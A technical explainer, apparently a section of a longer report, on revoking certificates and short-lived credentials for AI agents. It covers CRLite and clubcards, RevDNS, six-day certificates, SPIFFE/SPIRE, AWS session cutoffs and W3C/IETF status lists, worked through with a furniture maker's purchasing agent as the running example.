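The change mattered more to other software than to browsers. Let's Encrypt warned people who used its certificates for private networks to make sure their programs could handle certificates without an OCSP address. It expected most OCSP software to keep running because it fails open, but this also means that a program can stop checking for revocation without anyone noticing. Alden (2025) writes in *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure* that Linux, unlike other operating systems, has no standard way for programs to share downloaded revocation lists. Software that runs agents can have these problems when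 it checks the certificate of a tool's server.

### How a filter cascade works

Let's Encrypt's return to revocation lists would have achieved little if every browser had to download them. *CRLite*, a 2017 design by Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, solved this problem by having one central service collect all the lists, compress them and send the result to every browser.

The design builds on Liu and colleagues' idea, in which the browser checks a Bloom filter and downloads the full list to settle false alarms. Larisch and colleagues noticed that the download is unnecessary if the filter's builder knows every certificate that a browser could meet. The builder can then test them all in advance and put every false alarm into another filter.

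Suppose only twelve certificates exist, A to L. The authorities have revoked A, B and C, and the other nine are valid.

1. The builder puts A, B and C into filter 1, then tests the nine valid certificates against it. It wrongly flags two of them, D and E.
2. The builder puts D and E into filter 2 and tests A, B and C against it. It wrongly flags B.
3. The builder puts B into filter 3 and tests D and E against it. It flags neither, so no mistakes remain and the builder stops.

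A browser checks the filters in order and stops at the first one that doesn't flag the certificate. The certificate is valid if that is filter 1 or 3, and revoked if that is filter 2 or if all three filters flag it.

| Certificate | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | no | | | valid |
| A | flagged | no | | revoked |
| D | flagged | flagged | no | valid |
| B | flagged | flagged | flagged | revoked |

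The filters get smaller quickly. Larisch and colleagues set the error rates so that filter 1 wrongly flags about 0.7 valid certificates for every revoked one, and each later filter holds about 0.7 times as many certificates as the one before. For $r$ revoked certificates out of $n$ in total, the whole cascade takes about

$$1.44\,r\log_2\frac{n}{r} + 4.2\,r$$

bits. In January 2017 the team counted 30 million certificates, of which 12.7 million were revoked. The formula gives about 6 bits for each revocation, or 9.5 MB in all, and the actual filter came to 10 MB. Chrome's list, the CRLSet, used 110 bits for each revocation.

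Because Firefox already has the list of revoked certificates, it can fail closed without the risk that a slow responder will block connections. Checking the list also doesn't reveal to anyone which sites the user visits.

### Clubcards

Mozilla soon built CRLite into Firefox as an experimental feature but didn't switch it on for everyone. The filters grew as the web did. By mid-2024 a full cascade took about 18 MB and each daily update about 800 kB, so a user would have had to download about 26 MB every ten days (Schanck 2025, *Clubcards for the WebPKI*). Schanck, an engineer at Mozilla, replaced the cascade with a structure called a clubcard, which differs from it in two ways.

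A clubcard has only two stages. The first is a filter that flags every revoked certificate and some valid ones, as before. The second stores one bit, meaning "revoked" or "valid", for each certificate that the filter flags, without storing the certificate itself. A calculation on the certificate's serial number and the issuer's key finds the bit, which is meaningless if the builder didn't know about the certificate. Mike Hamburg proposed this two-stage design in 2022, and it comes close to the smallest possible size for a single set.

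Schanck's own addition was to divide the certificates by issuer first. To pick out $r$ revoked certificates among $n$ when all are equally likely to be revoked, a file needs about $nH(r/n)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Encoding each issuer's certificates separately saves space because issuers revoke at different rates. Suppose two authorities have a million certificates each, and one has revoked 10% and the other 0.1%. Encoded as one group, with a combined revocation rate of 5.05%, the two million certificates need about 577,000 bits. Encoded separately, they need 469,000 and 11,000 bits, 17% less in total. Revocation is very uneven in practice, so the saving is larger. On 31 October 2024, Mozilla counted 903 million certificates and 8.7 million revocations. The theoretical minimum was about 8.9 MB for a single group and 6.3 MB with certificates grouped by issuer.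 The clubcard took 7.0 MB, less than half of the 15.1 MB that the old cascade needed for the same data.

Schanck also calculated how much a mass revocation like Heartbleed's would add to the file. An authority with 180 million certificates, 0.1% of them revoked, adds about 0.29 MB. If it revoked half of its certificates at random, it would add 25.4 MB. If a week-long mistake made it revoke all 14 million certificates from that week, it would add 10.6 MB with certificates grouped only by issuer in the clubcard, but 0.27 MB with them also grouped by expiry date, because a group in which everything is revoked needs almost no data. For the same reason, an agent platform that had to revoke every credential from one bad week could send a short notice, as long as its verifiers could tell which week a credential came from.

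### What Firefox users download

Mozilla turned on the new version of CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137. *CRLite* (2025) describes a 4 MB download every 45 days, with small updates every 12 hours in between, and compares the total with two alternatives.

| | Revocations covered | Download per day | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public revocation lists | all, about 4 million | 300 MB | daily |
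| Chrome's CRLSet | about 35,000 | 600 kB | daily |
| CRLite in Firefox | all, about 4 million | 300 kB | every 12 hours |

Firefox also set up secure connections faster. OCSP queries had delayed them by a median of 100 milliseconds. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose to 80%, the median setup time fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla planned for Firefox 142 and later to stop sending OCSP queries for the most common type of certificate, for which the authority checks only that the owner controls the domain name. Mozilla later prepared a release for Android.

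Mozilla's comparison with Chrome is correct but makes Chrome look worse than it is. In 2024 Google began adding certificates to the CRLSet when their owners had reported a stolen or exposed key. That October, Schanck counted 28,575 such revocations in the public lists and 28,669 certificates in the CRLSet, which suggests that Chrome had nearly all of them. Mozilla objects that about half of all revocations have no stated reason and that owners may not want to admit a security problem. After Heartbleed, most of the owners who should have revoked a certificate never did, so it seems unwise to rely on owners to report the reason accurately. Firefox can cover every revocation with half the data Chrome uses, so Chrome saves very little by leaving some out.

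Although CRLite covers "all revocations", it could answer 93% of revocation checks in the test version of Firefox. Another 5% were for certificates that the download didn't cover, and 2% came from users who had not downloaded anything. Schanck thinks that most of the uncovered certificates were either very new or from private authorities.

CRLite is also slow for an agent. The authority has to publish a revocation, Mozilla has to collect it, and Firefox has to fetch the next update, which can be 12 hours away. At one call a second, a thief could make 43,200 calls in that time. APNIC considers every current form of certificate revocation far too slow, and notes that attackers now break in and steal data within hours. A 12-hour delay is good for a website that may keep the same certificate for months, but it would be useless for the furniture maker's one-hour token.

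### RevDNS

*Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) proposes a rival design, RevDNS, that keeps the online check but sends it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into internet addresses. The paper proposes this because Akamai now serves 62% of all revocation responses, so a failure at that one company could affect most of the web.

Under RevDNS, the authority publishes each revoked serial number as a signed DNS record. For a number with no record, DNS returns a signed statement that no records exist between two neighbouring entries, which shows that no serial number in that gap is revoked. Resolvers, the servers that internet providers use to look up names for their customers, can store this statement and use it to answer later queries about any number in the gap. The researchers estimate that resolvers would handle 99.8% of checks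 without contacting an authority, and that Let's Encrypt could cover 612 million certificates with 345 MB of records. The check reveals little new to the resolver, which generally already knows which website the customer looked up.

RevDNS would not need a large download, and a revocation could spread as soon as cached DNS answers expired. The researchers promise real-time checks, but resolvers commonly keep DNS answers for hours or days, so authorities would have to set much shorter limits and accept more queries to get close to real time. A browser that received no answer would still have to choose between failing open and failing closed. Authorities and browser makers would also both have to adopt the system, and Must-Staple failed at that step. According to APNIC, a 2017 proposal to put OCSP replies into DNS made no progress in the IETF.

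### The need for a complete list

CRLite gives reliable answers only about certificates that were included when its filters were built. Suppose an authority issues a thirteenth certificate, M, after the filters in the example above are finished. If filter 1 flagged M by chance and filter 2 did not, the browser would wrongly treat M as revoked. If filter 1 did not flag M, which is more likely, the browser would accept M even after the authority revoked it. Firefox avoids both mistakes by first checking whether its filter covers the certificate and using another method if it does not.

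The builder can find nearly every certificate through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can add certificates but nobody can delete them. Its designers wanted to expose authorities that issue certificates to the wrong people. Browsers refuse certificates without proof of logging, so authorities must log any certificate they want browsers to accept.

Agent credentials mostly don't meet this condition. An OAuth access token passes between one issuer and the services that trust it, and the standard doesn't require anyone to log it. A company might well object to a public log that showed how many agents it runs and which suppliers they deal with. A certificate log can also take up to 24 hours to show a new entry, so a fifteen-minute agent credential would expire long before any filter covered it. If an agent can make a narrower copy of its token for another agent without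 contacting the issuer, even the issuer doesn't have a complete list of tokens.

The list doesn't have to be public, however. Larisch and colleagues also describe a version in which the authorities help build the filter from their own records. The furniture maker's identity server has a record of every token it has signed and could build a filter for its three verifiers. But it would gain almost nothing, because a plain list of the few tokens it has revoked in the past hour would be just as easy to send.

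Compressing the list becomes worthwhile for a verifier that deals with very many issuers, such as a payment company that accepts agents from thousands of firms. Each firm has its own identity server and records, so the payment company would need all of them to contribute to the list. The registry of non-human identities proposed by one industry group could provide such a list for agents that keep the same identity for months. It would not cover the short-lived tokens those agents use for each task unless every issuer reported them too.

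## Six-day certificates and one-hour workload identities: letting credentials expire

The furniture maker gains little by listing its revoked one-hour tokens, because each one expires within the hour anyway. Some engineers have concluded more broadly that if every credential expired soon enough, nobody would have to revoke any. Website owners can now get certificates that last less than a week, and many companies give their internal software certificates that last an hour.

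### Rivest's argument

Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that the verifier should decide how recent the evidence that a certificate is still valid must be, because the verifier bears the risk. If an electronic lock admits a former employee to a sensitive room, the company that runs the lock suffers, not the authority that signed the employee's certificate. A verifier that wants evidence at most a day old can't use a revocation list that comes out weekly.

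Rivest also wanted the holder to fetch the evidence. The verifier specifies how recent the evidence must be and keeps no record of the request while the holder gets it. This saves the verifier work and makes it harder to overwhelm with traffic. The simplest recent evidence is a newly issued certificate, which an employee dismissed yesterday can't get.

Under this rule, the payment company could refuse any token more than ten minutes old, while the marketplace accepted tokens for the full hour. The thief who copied the ten o'clock token at 10:05 could have used it at the payment company for only five minutes. But the agent would need a new token for almost every payment.

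An ordinary certificate isn't guaranteed to stay valid, because the authority may revoke it at any moment. Rivest proposed certificates with a guaranteed period, in which the issuer stands by the statement whatever happens, followed by a period in which the statement is probably still true. A verifier could accept a "probable" certificate for a small purchase but require a guaranteed one for a large purchase.

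Rivest's scheme handles stolen keys separately, because a new employment certificate shows that Alice still works for the company but not that she alone has her key. The owner of a stolen key signs a note with that key declaring it invalid. A network of bureaus collects these notes and gives every other key holder a dated statement that nobody has reported their key stolen. Verifiers can ask for a recent statement. The scheme uses no revocation lists, but it still depends on somebody noticing and reporting the theft, and until then a thief can obtain the same statement as the owner.

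McDaniel and Rubin (2000), in *A Response to “Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?”*, separated Rivest's assumptions about how people use certificates from the properties of revocation lists. They compared three settings and found that in some of them a list is the most efficient way to distribute revocations. If a verifier sees 10,000 employees of one company in a day, it can download one list, whereas in Rivest's scheme each employee has to fetch a new certificate.

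Naor and Nissim (1998) also worried about the burden of constantly reissuing certificates. Their *Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update* describes a scheme in which one common message updates all the certificates at once. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, thought that revocation was needlessly expensive and confusing because its designers had misunderstood basic matters such as risk management. Software now does most of the renewal work, which makes Rivest's proposal much more practical than it was in 1998.

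### Six-day certificates

In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, a little under seven days, available to everyone. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that short lifetimes help because revocation is so unreliable that many programs go on accepting a stolen certificate until it expires, which can take 90 days. A 160-hour certificate cuts that maximum by a factor of more than 13.

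Ristić (2025) found in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that several popular certificate authorities' OCSP replies were valid for about seven days. A browser that checks only the expiry date of a six-day certificate is therefore at least as well protected as one that relied on a stored copy of one of those replies.

Six-day certificates would have helped after Heartbleed, when 87% of the owners at risk had not revoked their certificates after three weeks. Once an owner had patched the server and renewed with a new key, the stolen key would have been useless within a week. If the owner had renewed with the old key, the thief could have used the new certificate too.

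In August 2023, the CA/Browser Forum voted to make OCSP optional and to create a category of short-lived certificates, which authorities may revoke but don't have to. These certificates can now last at most seven days. Ristić expects two tiers, with certificates of up to 47 days for most sites and up to seven days for those that want better security. He calls this a plausible way to solve the revocation problem without revoking certificates. He adds that people rarely hear of attacks using stolen website keys, so the benefit is hard to measure.

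Few sites seem to have chosen the new six-day certificates. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many site owners haven't fully automated renewal and aren't comfortable with so short a lifetime. It requires the short lifetime only for certificates that name an IP address instead of a domain, since IP addresses change hands more often. In the sample used in *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?*, 1.9% of certificates lasted up to seven days, while 84.6% lasted 90 to 100 days. The 1.9% overstates demand for Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates, because it includes one-day certificates that GlobalSign issues for a single security product.

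The same study found that owners renewed 6.0% of certificates lasting about a year only after expiry, compared with 0.4% of 90-day certificates. Frequent renewal evidently doesn't have to cause more lapses. But the comparison can't prove that shorter lifetimes prevent them, because owners who choose 90-day certificates had probably already automated renewal.

### A marker for "no revocation available"

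A verifier that fails closed would refuse a valid short-lived certificate that has no revocation list or OCSP server. RFC 9608, an IETF standard from June 2024, solves this by defining a marker in the certificate that means the authority will never publish revocation information about it. The verifier then skips the revocation check and relies on the expiry date.

The authority's signature covers the marker, so a thief can't add it to an ordinary certificate to avoid a revocation check. A certificate with the marker can't also contain the address of a revocation list or an OCSP server. Authorities can't put the marker in certificates they use to sign other certificates.

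The marker helps a verifier tell whether a certificate has no revocation status or an attacker has blocked access to it. But if an authority issues a marked certificate to the wrong person, it can't correct the mistake, and a verifier that follows the standard will accept the certificate until it expires. The marker therefore makes sense only where the issuer can tolerate that delay.

### Ordinary certificates are getting shorter too

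The industry is also cutting the maximum lifetime of ordinary certificates, which will fall to 47 days by 2029 (Helme 2026, *Blink and You'll Miss Them*). Let's Encrypt is shortening its certificates' lifetimes faster than the rules require, and ISRG, the nonprofit that runs it, gives the dates in *From 90 to 45*.

| From | Longest lifetime the rules allow | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
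| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

After the first step, the share of new certificates lasting more than 200 days quickly fell from 4.0% to 0.14%, according to TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed 8.7 Billion SSL Certificates in Q1 2026*. Shorter lifetimes also make revocation more efficient, as Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) points out. If owners revoke at the same rate, halving the lifetime roughly halves the length of the revocation list.

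A short lifetime protects people only if the issuer checks again before it renews. Let's Encrypt currently lets a domain holder reuse a proof of control for 30 days. Somebody who sells a domain right after proving control could get a last certificate 30 days later and use it for another 90, or 120 days in all. Under Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), the reuse period falls to ten days and the certificate lifetime to 64, so the worst case falls to 74 days. In 2028 the reuse period falls to seven hours and the certificate lifetime to 45 days, so the worst case is little more than 45 days.

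### One-hour certificates for software

Website certificates identify servers, but an agent calling a tool is a client. Let's Encrypt (2026) set 8 July 2026 as the end date for its client certificates. *Let's Encrypt Changes Its Root Certificates on May 13* (webhosting.today, 2026) explains that operators who had used them to control access to internal services had to find another certificate authority. Large companies commonly run their own for this purpose.

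SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for identifying workloads, which are running programs such as databases or AI agents. It gives each workload a name like spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing and a short-lived credential that proves the name. SPIRE, the standard software that implements SPIFFE, consists of a central server that issues the credentials and a helper program on each machine. The helper is called an "agent" in SPIRE, but it has nothing to do with AI. In their August post, Fisher and Galluzzo list SPIFFE among the existing standards that companies can use for AI agents.

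SPIRE issues and withdraws the purchasing agent's certificate as follows.

1. An administrator registers the agent on the server, giving its name, the machines it may run on, and features by which to recognise it, such as its user account or software image.
2. The helper on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The helper creates a private key for the agent and sends the server a request. The server returns a signed certificate that lasts an hour by default.
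4. The agent's software asks the helper for its certificate through a local connection, without a password. The helper finds out from the operating system which program is asking and compares its features with the registration.
5. After about half an hour, the helper creates a new key, gets a new certificate and passes both to the agent's software.
6. To remove the agent, the administrator deletes its registration. The helper learns of this within seconds and stops renewing the certificate. The administrator can also evict a whole machine, but its helper may be able to prove itself and rejoin, so SPIRE has a separate command to ban a machine.

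The program starts without a stored password, so a thief won't find one in its configuration files. Each renewal also changes the key, which avoids the mistake many website owners made of reusing keys.

### Refusing to renew

Deleting the registration doesn't cancel the certificate the agent already has. Suppose the helper renewed it at 10:30 and a thief copied the new certificate and its key. If the administrator deletes the registration at 10:31, the thief can go on using them until 11:30. When a certificate lasts an hour and renews halfway, a thief with the latest copy can use it for 30 to 60 minutes after the deletion. At one call a second, that is 1,800 to 3,600 calls.

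The administrator still has to delete the registration, and nothing in the renewal process prompts them to do it. SPIRE checks that the right program is running on the right machine. An agent misled by a planted email is still the right program, so it passes the check every half hour for as long as it runs. Bradshaw's procurement assistant would have passed too. A thief who controls the machine may also be able to collect each new certificate.

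Better checks at renewal would help with some of this. The Coalition for Secure AI wants systems to check the signature of an agent's code and model at every critical operation. That would catch an agent whose code somebody has altered, but not one that has been misled, because its code and model are unchanged. To stop a misled agent, the issuer needs information about what the agent has been doing, or a person has to intervene. Another approach makes renewal depend on a regular heartbeat from whoever started the agent.

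In urgent cases, SPIRE can replace the server's signing key and tell every verifier to stop trusting the old one. This invalidates every certificate signed with the old key, including uncompromised ones, so it is better suited to a break-in at the issuer than to a single bad agent.

### Denying everything issued before a set time

Cloud providers can revoke credentials more selectively. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can take on a role, a named set of permissions, and receive temporary keys for a session. A session lasts an hour by default and up to twelve hours if the administrator allows it. To end the sessions of a compromised role, AWS attaches a rule to the role that denies every action to any session that began before a certain time, instead of canceling the keys one by one.

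Suppose the furniture maker runs 40 copies of its agent under one role, and a thief has copied the keys of one session. At 10:25 an administrator revokes the role's active sessions. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds ahead to give the rule time to spread, then refuses calls from all 40 sessions, including the stolen one. The healthy agents request new sessions, which start after the cutoff, and continue working.

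The method needs no list of sessions, and one timestamp can stop any number of them. But the administrator must first close the route the thief used to get in, because a thief who can still take on the role will start a newer session.

AWS can do this because it both issues the keys and checks the role's rules on every call. The furniture maker's payment company belongs to someone else. It could apply the same kind of cutoff to any token that records when it was issued, but somebody would have to build a channel to send it the cutoff time.

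### How long an outage the holders can survive

When an issuer stops working, credentials that depend on renewal run out, and healthy programs stop along with compromised ones. The time a holder can last depends on when it renews:

$$T = L - R$$

Here $L$ is the credential's lifetime, $R$ is its age when the holder first tries to renew it, and $T$ is the longest outage the holder can survive. Let's Encrypt advises renewing after about two thirds of the lifetime. Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs* reports that Certbot, a free program that maintains certificates for more than 31 million websites, does the same, except that it renews certificates with lifetimes under ten days halfway through.

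| Credential | Lifetime | First renewal attempt | Longest outage survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt default, 2026 | 90 days | day 60 | 30 days |
| Let's Encrypt default, 2028 | 45 days | day 30 | 15 days |
| Six-day certificate | 160 hours | hour 80 | 80 hours |
| SPIRE default | 60 minutes | minute 30 | 30 minutes |
| Fifteen-minute agent credential | 15 minutes | minute 7.5 | 7.5 minutes |

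The longest outage an agent is sure to survive equals the minimum time a thief with its latest certificate has left when the issuer refuses renewal. If the agent renews a one-hour certificate every ten minutes, it can survive a 50-minute outage, but the thief has 50 to 60 minutes left. If it renews at minute 50, the thief may have as little as ten minutes, but an outage longer than ten minutes could stop the agent. The thief can have up to 60 minutes under either schedule, and only a shorter certificate lifetime lowers that maximum.

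Let's Encrypt had such an outage on 8 May 2026. It stopped issuing certificates at 18:37 UTC and resumed 146 minutes later, at 21:03, according to *Let's Encrypt's Generation Y Intermediates Go Live Today* (2026). Let's Encrypt (2026) traced the problem to a missing field in the certificates linking its new signing keys to its old ones, and moved its six-day certificates back to the previous keys. A website due to renew its six-day certificate at 18:37 still had 80 hours left, so the halt used about 3% of that time. If the same halt had hit a company's only SPIRE server, the first hourly certificates would have expired at 19:07 and the last by 19:37, 86 minutes before the server resumed issuing.

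The formula covers only programs that already have a credential. An agent that starts during the outage, under a new name on a new machine, has no earlier credential to use and can't work. Companies that start a new agent for each task are therefore more exposed to issuer outages than the table shows.

Shorter certificate lifetimes can use up the safety margin in an old renewal schedule without causing an outage. A script that renews a website's certificate on day 60 had 30 days to spare with 90-day certificates, but will have only four with 64-day ones. A script that waits until day 80 will leave the site with an expired certificate for 16 days. Let's Encrypt tells owners to search their scripts for numbers such as 60, 80 and 83 before the change in February.

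### Clocks and crowds

A verifier compares the expiry time with its own clock. If the payment company's clock is ten minutes slow, the company accepts an expired token for ten extra minutes and may refuse a new one because its start time appears to be in the future. If the clock is ten minutes fast, the company refuses a fifteen-minute credential after five minutes. An error of that size hardly matters for a 90-day certificate.

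Let's Encrypt backdates its certificates by an hour so that computers with slow clocks accept them immediately. This doesn't help when a clock is more than an hour slow. In November 2012, two time servers at the US Naval Observatory reported the year as 2000 for about an hour. Some Windows networks that copied the wrong time then refused valid logins, because their login system rejects requests when the two computers' clocks differ by more than five minutes.

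Renewals can also arrive together. If a company starts 36,000 agents at nine o'clock with one-hour certificates that renew halfway through, they all request new ones at 9:30. Spread evenly over half an hour, that would be 20 requests a second. If they all arrive within one minute, it is 600 a second. An outage can cause a similar surge, because every agent whose renewal failed tries again as soon as the issuer is back.

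AWS had a version of this problem in October 2025, with leases on servers instead of credentials. One of its systems holds a lease on each physical server in its Virginia data centres and must renew it regularly. A database failure blocked renewals for more than two hours, so leases expired. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out, and every failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, which took about three hours.

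The usual way to prevent programs started together from renewing together is for each to add a random delay. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, goes further with ACME Renewal Information, which it uses to tell each site's software when to renew. It can then spread out the renewals, and can move them earlier if it finds that it must replace many certificates.

### How short a lifetime should be

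Fisher and Galluzzo warn that many companies run short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials and permissions should be just as short-lived, but they don't say how many companies do this.

In its earlier concept paper, NIST also asked whether an agent's identity should last for a single task or stay fixed, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the Future of AI Security* notes. With SPIFFE, a company may not have to choose, because the purchasing agent can keep one name for years while the certificate that proves the name changes every half hour. The lasting name makes it possible to trace what the agent did. Giving each task a new identity makes it easier to stop one task without disturbing the others, but the company has many more registrations to create and delete.

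Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) don't think expiry is enough for agent tokens. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, they keep token lifetimes short, but note that revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if services check tokens entirely offline. They would add a service that verifiers can check with to see whether a token is still valid, and they consider the extra delay acceptable because network access is now nearly universal.

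That seems reasonable for payments, where a thief can do a lot of damage in half an hour. But it makes every call depend on the issuer again. If the issuer goes down for ten minutes, a carrier that relies on hourly certificates, renewed after 30 minutes, can keep accepting bookings from agents that were already running.

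## Status lists from W3C and the IETF: one bit per credential

A status list is a small file that records whether each of an issuer's credentials has been revoked. Each credential has its own numbered position in the list, and the bit at that position is 0 while the credential is valid and 1 once the issuer has revoked it. A payment company that wants fresher information than an expiry date gives can download the list, keep it for a few minutes, and look up any credential there instead of asking the issuer about every call.

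Two standards define status lists. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) finished on 15 May 2025, is designed for verifiable credentials. The IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) covers several kinds of signed token, including OAuth access tokens. The IETF's steering group approved it on 4 June 2026, according to the draft's public review record (IETF, *Token Status List (TSL)*, 2026). In late November it was still with the IETF's editors and had no RFC number.

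### Looking up one credential

Suppose the furniture maker gives its purchasing agent a 90-day verifiable credential stating that the agent may buy for the company. The furniture maker uses a W3C status list of the minimum length, 131,072 positions.

1. The furniture maker creates a string of 131,072 zeros. At eight bits to a byte, that is 16,384 bytes, or 16 KB.
2. It picks an unused position at random, say 70,412, and writes that number and the list's web address into the credential before signing it.
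3. It compresses the string, signs it along with the dates between which the list is valid, and publishes the result at that address. A string of almost nothing but zeros compresses very well. The W3C standard illustrates this with a list that has two revoked credentials and takes up 135 bytes.
4. The agent shows its credential to the payment company, which checks the signature and expiry date. The payment company then downloads the list and checks the list's own signature and dates.
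5. It decompresses the list, finds a 0 at position 70,412 and accepts the credential.
6. At 10:25 an engineer revokes the credential by changing that 0 to a 1, then signs and publishes the new version. The agent's copy of the credential stays the same, but the payment company refuses it after its next download.

The furniture maker can let somebody else host the status list, because altering the list would invalidate its signature. The list is an ordinary file, so a company with servers around the world can keep copies of it, and the furniture maker's identity server doesn't have to answer each check.

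The organisation that publishes the list can differ from the one that issued the credential. A supplier marketplace could issue credentials to its customers' agents and let a security firm decide which to revoke, as long as verifiers trust both.

### How the revocation rate changes the size

Compression works on long runs of identical bits, so a list's size depends mostly on the share of credentials the issuer has revoked. Looker and colleagues compared status lists with plain lists of the revoked credentials' 16-byte identifiers, a rough stand-in for certificate revocation lists. The sizes exclude signatures and other data around the list.

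| Share revoked | Status list, 100,000 credentials | Status list, 1 million | Plain list, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 81 bytes | 442 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| 0.1% | 252 bytes | 2.2 KB | 16.4 KB |
| 1% | 1.4 KB | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 10% | 6.9 KB | 67.6 KB | 1.5 MB |
| 50% | 12.2 KB | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |
| 100% | 35 bytes | 144 bytes | 15.3 MB |

By proportion, a W3C list of the minimum length with 1% of its credentials revoked would take a little under 2 KB. A compressed status list is largest when half of the credentials are revoked, because randomly scattered bits have no pattern to compress, and it shrinks again beyond that point. An issuer that has to revoke everything after a break-in can therefore publish a tiny file, whereas a plain list of revoked credentials would be at its longest. After Heartbleed, the share of revoked website certificates rose from about 1% to 8%. A similar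 rise would take a status list for a million credentials from about 14 KB to between 44 and 68 KB.

Longley and colleagues advise issuers to assign positions at random, because positions assigned in order show roughly when the issuer created a credential and how many it has issued. The list would compress further if credentials likely to be revoked together, such as all those from one week, had neighbouring positions. With random positions, the furniture maker's list would be a few kilobytes larger, but it would hide how many agents the company runs. Outsiders can count only the revocations, because an unused position looks exactly like a valid credential.

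### Where the two standards differ

| | W3C | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 131,072 positions | none |
| Bits for each credential | one by default, more allowed | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| Suspension | a separate entry, in the same list or another | a third value, which needs at least two bits |
| Time to live | optional, in milliseconds | recommended, in seconds |
| Compression format | GZIP | ZLIB |
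| Signed wrapper | a verifiable credential | a JSON Web Token or its binary equivalent |
| Order of positions within a byte | from the left | from the right |

Suspension blocks a credential temporarily. Under the W3C standard, an issuer can reverse a suspension but not a revocation, and can give one credential separate entries for the two. Suspension could help with agents because an engineer who fears stopping a legitimate agent may take a long time to decide whether to revoke its credential. In the 31-minute theft described earlier, the engineer took eight minutes to confirm the alarm. If the monitoring software had suspended the credential at once, the thief would have begun to lose access during those eight minutes. After a false alarm, though, the agent would have to wait for each verifier to download a new list before it could work again.

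The IETF standard allows a credential only one status at a time, with 0 for valid, 1 for invalid and 2 for suspended. A list that uses suspension needs two bits for each credential and takes twice the space of a one-bit list before compression. A W3C list can also show that a newer version of a credential is available, or carry messages such as "pending review". The W3C standard doesn't require every verifier to support entries longer than one bit, so an issuer can't count on verifiers to read longer ones.

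The time to live is how long a verifier may keep its copy of the list before it should look for a new one. It is in milliseconds in W3C lists and in seconds in IETF lists. Five minutes is therefore 300,000 in a W3C list, and software that reads this as seconds will keep the list for about three and a half days.

The two standards also number the bits within each byte from opposite ends. Position 70,412 is the fifth place in its byte, so software that reads the furniture maker's W3C list the IETF way would check position 70,411 instead. It would miss the revocation and report the status of somebody else's credential. Both standards warn programmers about this kind of error, and the IETF draft includes sample lists for testing software.

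### What the issuer can and cannot see

With OCSP, the authority could see which website's certificate a browser was asking about. The W3C standard gives the example of a bar that checks a customer's age on a driving licence. If each licence had its own status page, the issuing office could see when the holder went to the bar. With a shared list, the office sees only that the bar downloaded a list of at least 131,072 positions. It learns even less if the bar uses a stored copy or gets the list from another company's server. The IETF draft also lets an issuer publish the addresses of all its lists, so that verifiers can fetch them in advance and the timing of a download reveals nothing.

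This protection has several limits.

- **Few real credentials.** If only 40 of the 131,072 positions are in use, the issuer knows that the verifier has met one of those 40 holders. The zeros in the unused positions fool outsiders but not the issuer.
- **Positions that identify the holder.** The list's address and the position together work like a serial number. If the marketplace and the carrier compare records, they can tell that the same agent dealt with both. Looker and colleagues recommend issuing batches of single-use credentials, each with its own position, though an issuer that revokes a whole batch at once may reveal that its members belong together.
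- **An issuer that cheats.** It can create a separate list for every credential, or put a unique web address into each one. A verifier that handles many credentials could notice that it is downloading almost as many lists as it sees credentials.
- **Verifiers that keep watching.** A former business partner can store an agent's position and check it every day to learn when the company suspends it. A new credential with a new position ends this, and Longley and colleagues suggest that an issuer might replace credentials every three months.

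Adding fake revocations can confuse observers, but anyone who can recognise the fakes can ignore them. Longley and colleagues note that the most private list would never change, but such a list would be of little use for revocation.

Most of this hardly matters for the furniture maker, since a company should know what its own agents are doing. It matters more when a platform issues credentials for many customers' agents, because the platform could otherwise learn which suppliers each customer uses, and it might compete with some of them.

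### Stored copies and the exposure window

A verifier keeps accepting a revoked credential until it replaces its stored list, and the delay can be almost twice the time to live. Suppose the furniture maker publishes a new list every 15 minutes and sets a time to live of 15 minutes. It publishes one at 10:00 and revokes a stolen credential at 10:01. The payment company downloads the 10:00 list at 10:14 and keeps it until 10:29, so the thief can use the credential for 28 minutes after it was revoked.

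The IETF draft describes two ways to count the time to live: from when the verifier downloads the list or from when the issuer signs it. The payment company in this example counted from its download, which Looker and colleagues recommend because it spreads out the requests to the server. If it had counted from the signing, it would have checked again at 10:15 and the thief would have had only 14 minutes, but every verifier would request the new list at about the same time. The furniture maker could avoid the choice by publishing a new list immediately after every revocation instead of waiting for the next quarter-hour.

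A much shorter time to live is practical when many agents share a list. If the payment company downloads the list every minute, it makes 1,440 requests a day, however many of the furniture maker's agents it deals with. Checking each call with the issuer would take 86,400 requests a day for a single agent that makes one call a second. Looker and colleagues warn that an issuer could, by mistake or on purpose, set the time to live so low that verifiers flood the server that hosts the list. They advise verifiers to set their own upper and lower limits on it.

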